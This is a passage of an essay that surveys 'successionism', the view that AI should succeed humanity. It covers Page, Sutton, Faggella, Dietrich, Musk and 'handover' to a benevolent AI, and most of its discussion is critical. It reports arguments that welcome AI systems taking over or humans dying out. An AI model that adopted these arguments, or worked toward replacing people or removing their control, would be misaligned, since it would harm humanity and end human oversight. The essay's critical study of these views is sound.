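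Even if developers solve all of this and their machines do exactly what they intend, the machines would have the values their developers hold or choose for them, which may differ from human values in general. People disagree about God, about eating animals and about what children owe their parents, so no successor could hold everyone's views. Rubin asks whether the "we" supposed to live on as machines includes Chinese peasants and African tribesmen. He suspects that the enthusiasts have imagined a world "people like themselves would like".

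Machines that redesign themselves might also keep very little of us. Rubin points out that humans still carry traits from distant ancestors because evolution builds on what already exists, whereas an engineer can discard it. The enthusiasts themselves find many faults in human nature that such an engineer might want to remove. If Moravec is right that human relationships have already produced most of their interesting stories, a superintelligence might reasonably lose interest in them.

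One could argue that the succession might be good even if the heirs don't share our values. Rubin imagines one of our distant ancestors, a large-eyed lemur, terrified after being transported to a modern city, and argues from this that we can't judge a robot world to be better than ours. But the lemur's terror doesn't make human life bad, and our descendants' lives might be wonderful in ways we can't appreciate. This possibility is a much weaker reason for handing over the world than the one Moravec offered, because almost any successor, even a terrible one, might be happy in some way we can't imagine.

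### Successionists after Moravec

Successionism is the view that a succession would be good or that people should bring it about. Moravec held it long before it had a name. Several people have since defended versions that differ significantly from Moravec's, Kurzweil's and Franklin's.

Larry Page, one of the founders of Google, argued with Elon Musk about whether the succession would be good at a party in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page described digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and thought the result would almost certainly be good as long as people let digital minds be free. Page accused Musk of being "speciesist", a word philosophers use for unjustified prejudice in favour of one's own species. If Tegmark remembers correctly, Page was more optimistic than Moravec, who wanted to write strict laws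 into the robots and admitted that the arrangement would be unstable. Kurzweil, whom Page had hired a few years earlier, expects human beings to be among the digital minds, but Page's argument doesn't depend on that.

Sutton puts less weight on continuity than Kurzweil, Moravec or Franklin. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a coming change from beings that replicate to beings that someone has designed and understands. Moravec and Kurzweil say that machines continue the old process, while Sutton welcomes them partly because they begin a new one. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Moravec would agree, but people who object to the killing of eight billion people usually do so for reasons unrelated to DNA.

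Price calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline of Landymore's article, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, goes too far, at least for Sutton, because he has talked about succession openly for years and accepting that something might happen is different from hoping for it.

Moravec was prepared to accept whatever successor competition produced, but Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would accept only one that earned his approval. In September 2025 he held a symposium in New York on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Vox reports that he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that might not be the best thing to carry the flame. He told the audience not to tie their moral hopes for ever to "23 chromosomes". Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious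 and good, so anyone who takes Faggella's condition seriously should oppose building a successor until we can.

Another person at the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company, set a lower standard. He told the Vox reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. But a culture can live on in this sense, as ancient Rome's has, without that being much comfort to the people who belonged to it.

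In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich reverses the evolutionary argument by blaming evolution for what is wrong with us. Male langur monkeys that take over a troop kill the previous male's infants, and Dietrich thinks that child abuse, rape and much other human wickedness have similar origins. We are also destroying other species. He therefore proposes to build machines that have only our good qualities, such as art, science and fairness, and then to "exit, stage left". He worries that such sensible machines might lack the sense of wonder that inspires art and science, but decides that the unsolved problems of philosophy would give them one.

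Dietrich at least offers a moral reason for the succession, which an appeal to cosmic evolution does not. But he is too quick to conclude that harmful behaviour can't be cured because it evolved. Murder rates in western Europe have fallen by more than nine-tenths since the late Middle Ages, far too fast for genetic change to explain. His machines might not stay good either. If they compete for energy and materials, selection could favour the ruthless ones, as it did among langurs. He also wants to teach them that it is normally wrong to harm another being. Machines that believed this couldn't get rid of us, so every human couple would have to agree to have no children, and Dietrich doesn't explain how that would happen.

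Musk has moved closer to Page's side since their argument. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines. Musk did judge human success by what happens to the machines, but he didn't quite say he was ready to replace humans. A real bootloader also stays on the disk, because the computer needs it every time it starts.

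*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a bolder version from an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". This treats a result of evolution as its purpose. Dr Pangloss reasons the same way in Voltaire's *Candide* when he says that noses exist to hold up spectacles.

### Merger and handover

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that the word "successionism" lets too many people escape criticism. According to *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), many influential people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but still want "posthumans" to take over from our species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Kurzweil fits this description well. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) gives the example of the investor Peter Thiel. When an interviewer asked him whether he would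 prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, and then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

Torres is right that a world of posthumans might have no room for ordinary people. But there is a large moral difference between a woman choosing to alter her own body and a machine replacing her without her consent. A merger becomes an objectionable succession when people who decline it can no longer live decent lives, for example because they can't earn a living or have no say in how the enhanced majority governs. Kurzweil promises that they will be well looked after, but their welfare would then depend on the generosity of others, as it does for Moravec's pensioners.

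A milder proposal attracted much more attention in late 2026. Under "handover", people would live in comfort but entrust the direction of the future to a very powerful and benevolent AI. This is also a succession, because humanity would lose its leading place. Teslo points out that it is hard to see what democracy would then mean, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the change. Moravec's retirement plan gave robots all the work but left people with the vote, which handover would remove or make irrelevant.

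Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety support the idea. The estimate is one newcomer's impression of a small community, not a survey result. Anthropic's chief executive has rejected handover, though Williams thinks his other writings suggest he supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is more sympathetic to the companies' predicament. He thinks most of their leaders know that handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent machines at all.

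If that is right, many people will support a succession without having concluded that it would be good. One of the AI developers Teslo met said that handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that nobody could stop superintelligence any more and the likely alternative was for everyone to die. His argument is only as strong as the evidence that nobody can stop it.

### Why the view spreads and what the public thinks

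Some critics explain the appeal of successionism psychologically. Many people who build AI accept that it might be disastrous but want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad that machines will outdo them at work they love. Believing that they are bringing humanity's noble heirs into the world removes both discomforts and lets them see themselves as heroes. Ideas that make people feel better tend to spread, whether or not they are true.

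This is plausible, but it doesn't refute anything. One could say something similar about people who fear AI, some of whom may enjoy knowing a terrible secret. The explanation also fits Moravec poorly, since he was building robots as a child, long before anyone had made him feel guilty about it. Platt did wonder whether Moravec's wish to become more than human came before his proof that it was a good idea. Moravec cheerfully suggested that something might have upset his endorphin levels early in life.

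Surveys rarely ask directly whether machines should replace humanity. In a 2025 poll of American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, about 5 percent wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as fast as possible. Nearly two-thirds said nobody should build it until scientists have shown it is safe and controllable, or nobody should ever build it. Respondents could have given either answer without thinking about succession, but someone who insists on controllable machines is unlikely to want them to take over.

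A 2019 study by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber addressed the moral question more directly by asking people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Most didn't think losing the last 20 percent was the worst part, apparently because they were thinking about the people who would die and not about the future that would be lost. When the researchers described that future as long and extremely good, most respondents did think extinction was uniquely bad. Successionists offer a splendid future with different inhabitants, which might answer the worry about the lost future but doesn't address most respondents' initial concern for the people who would die.
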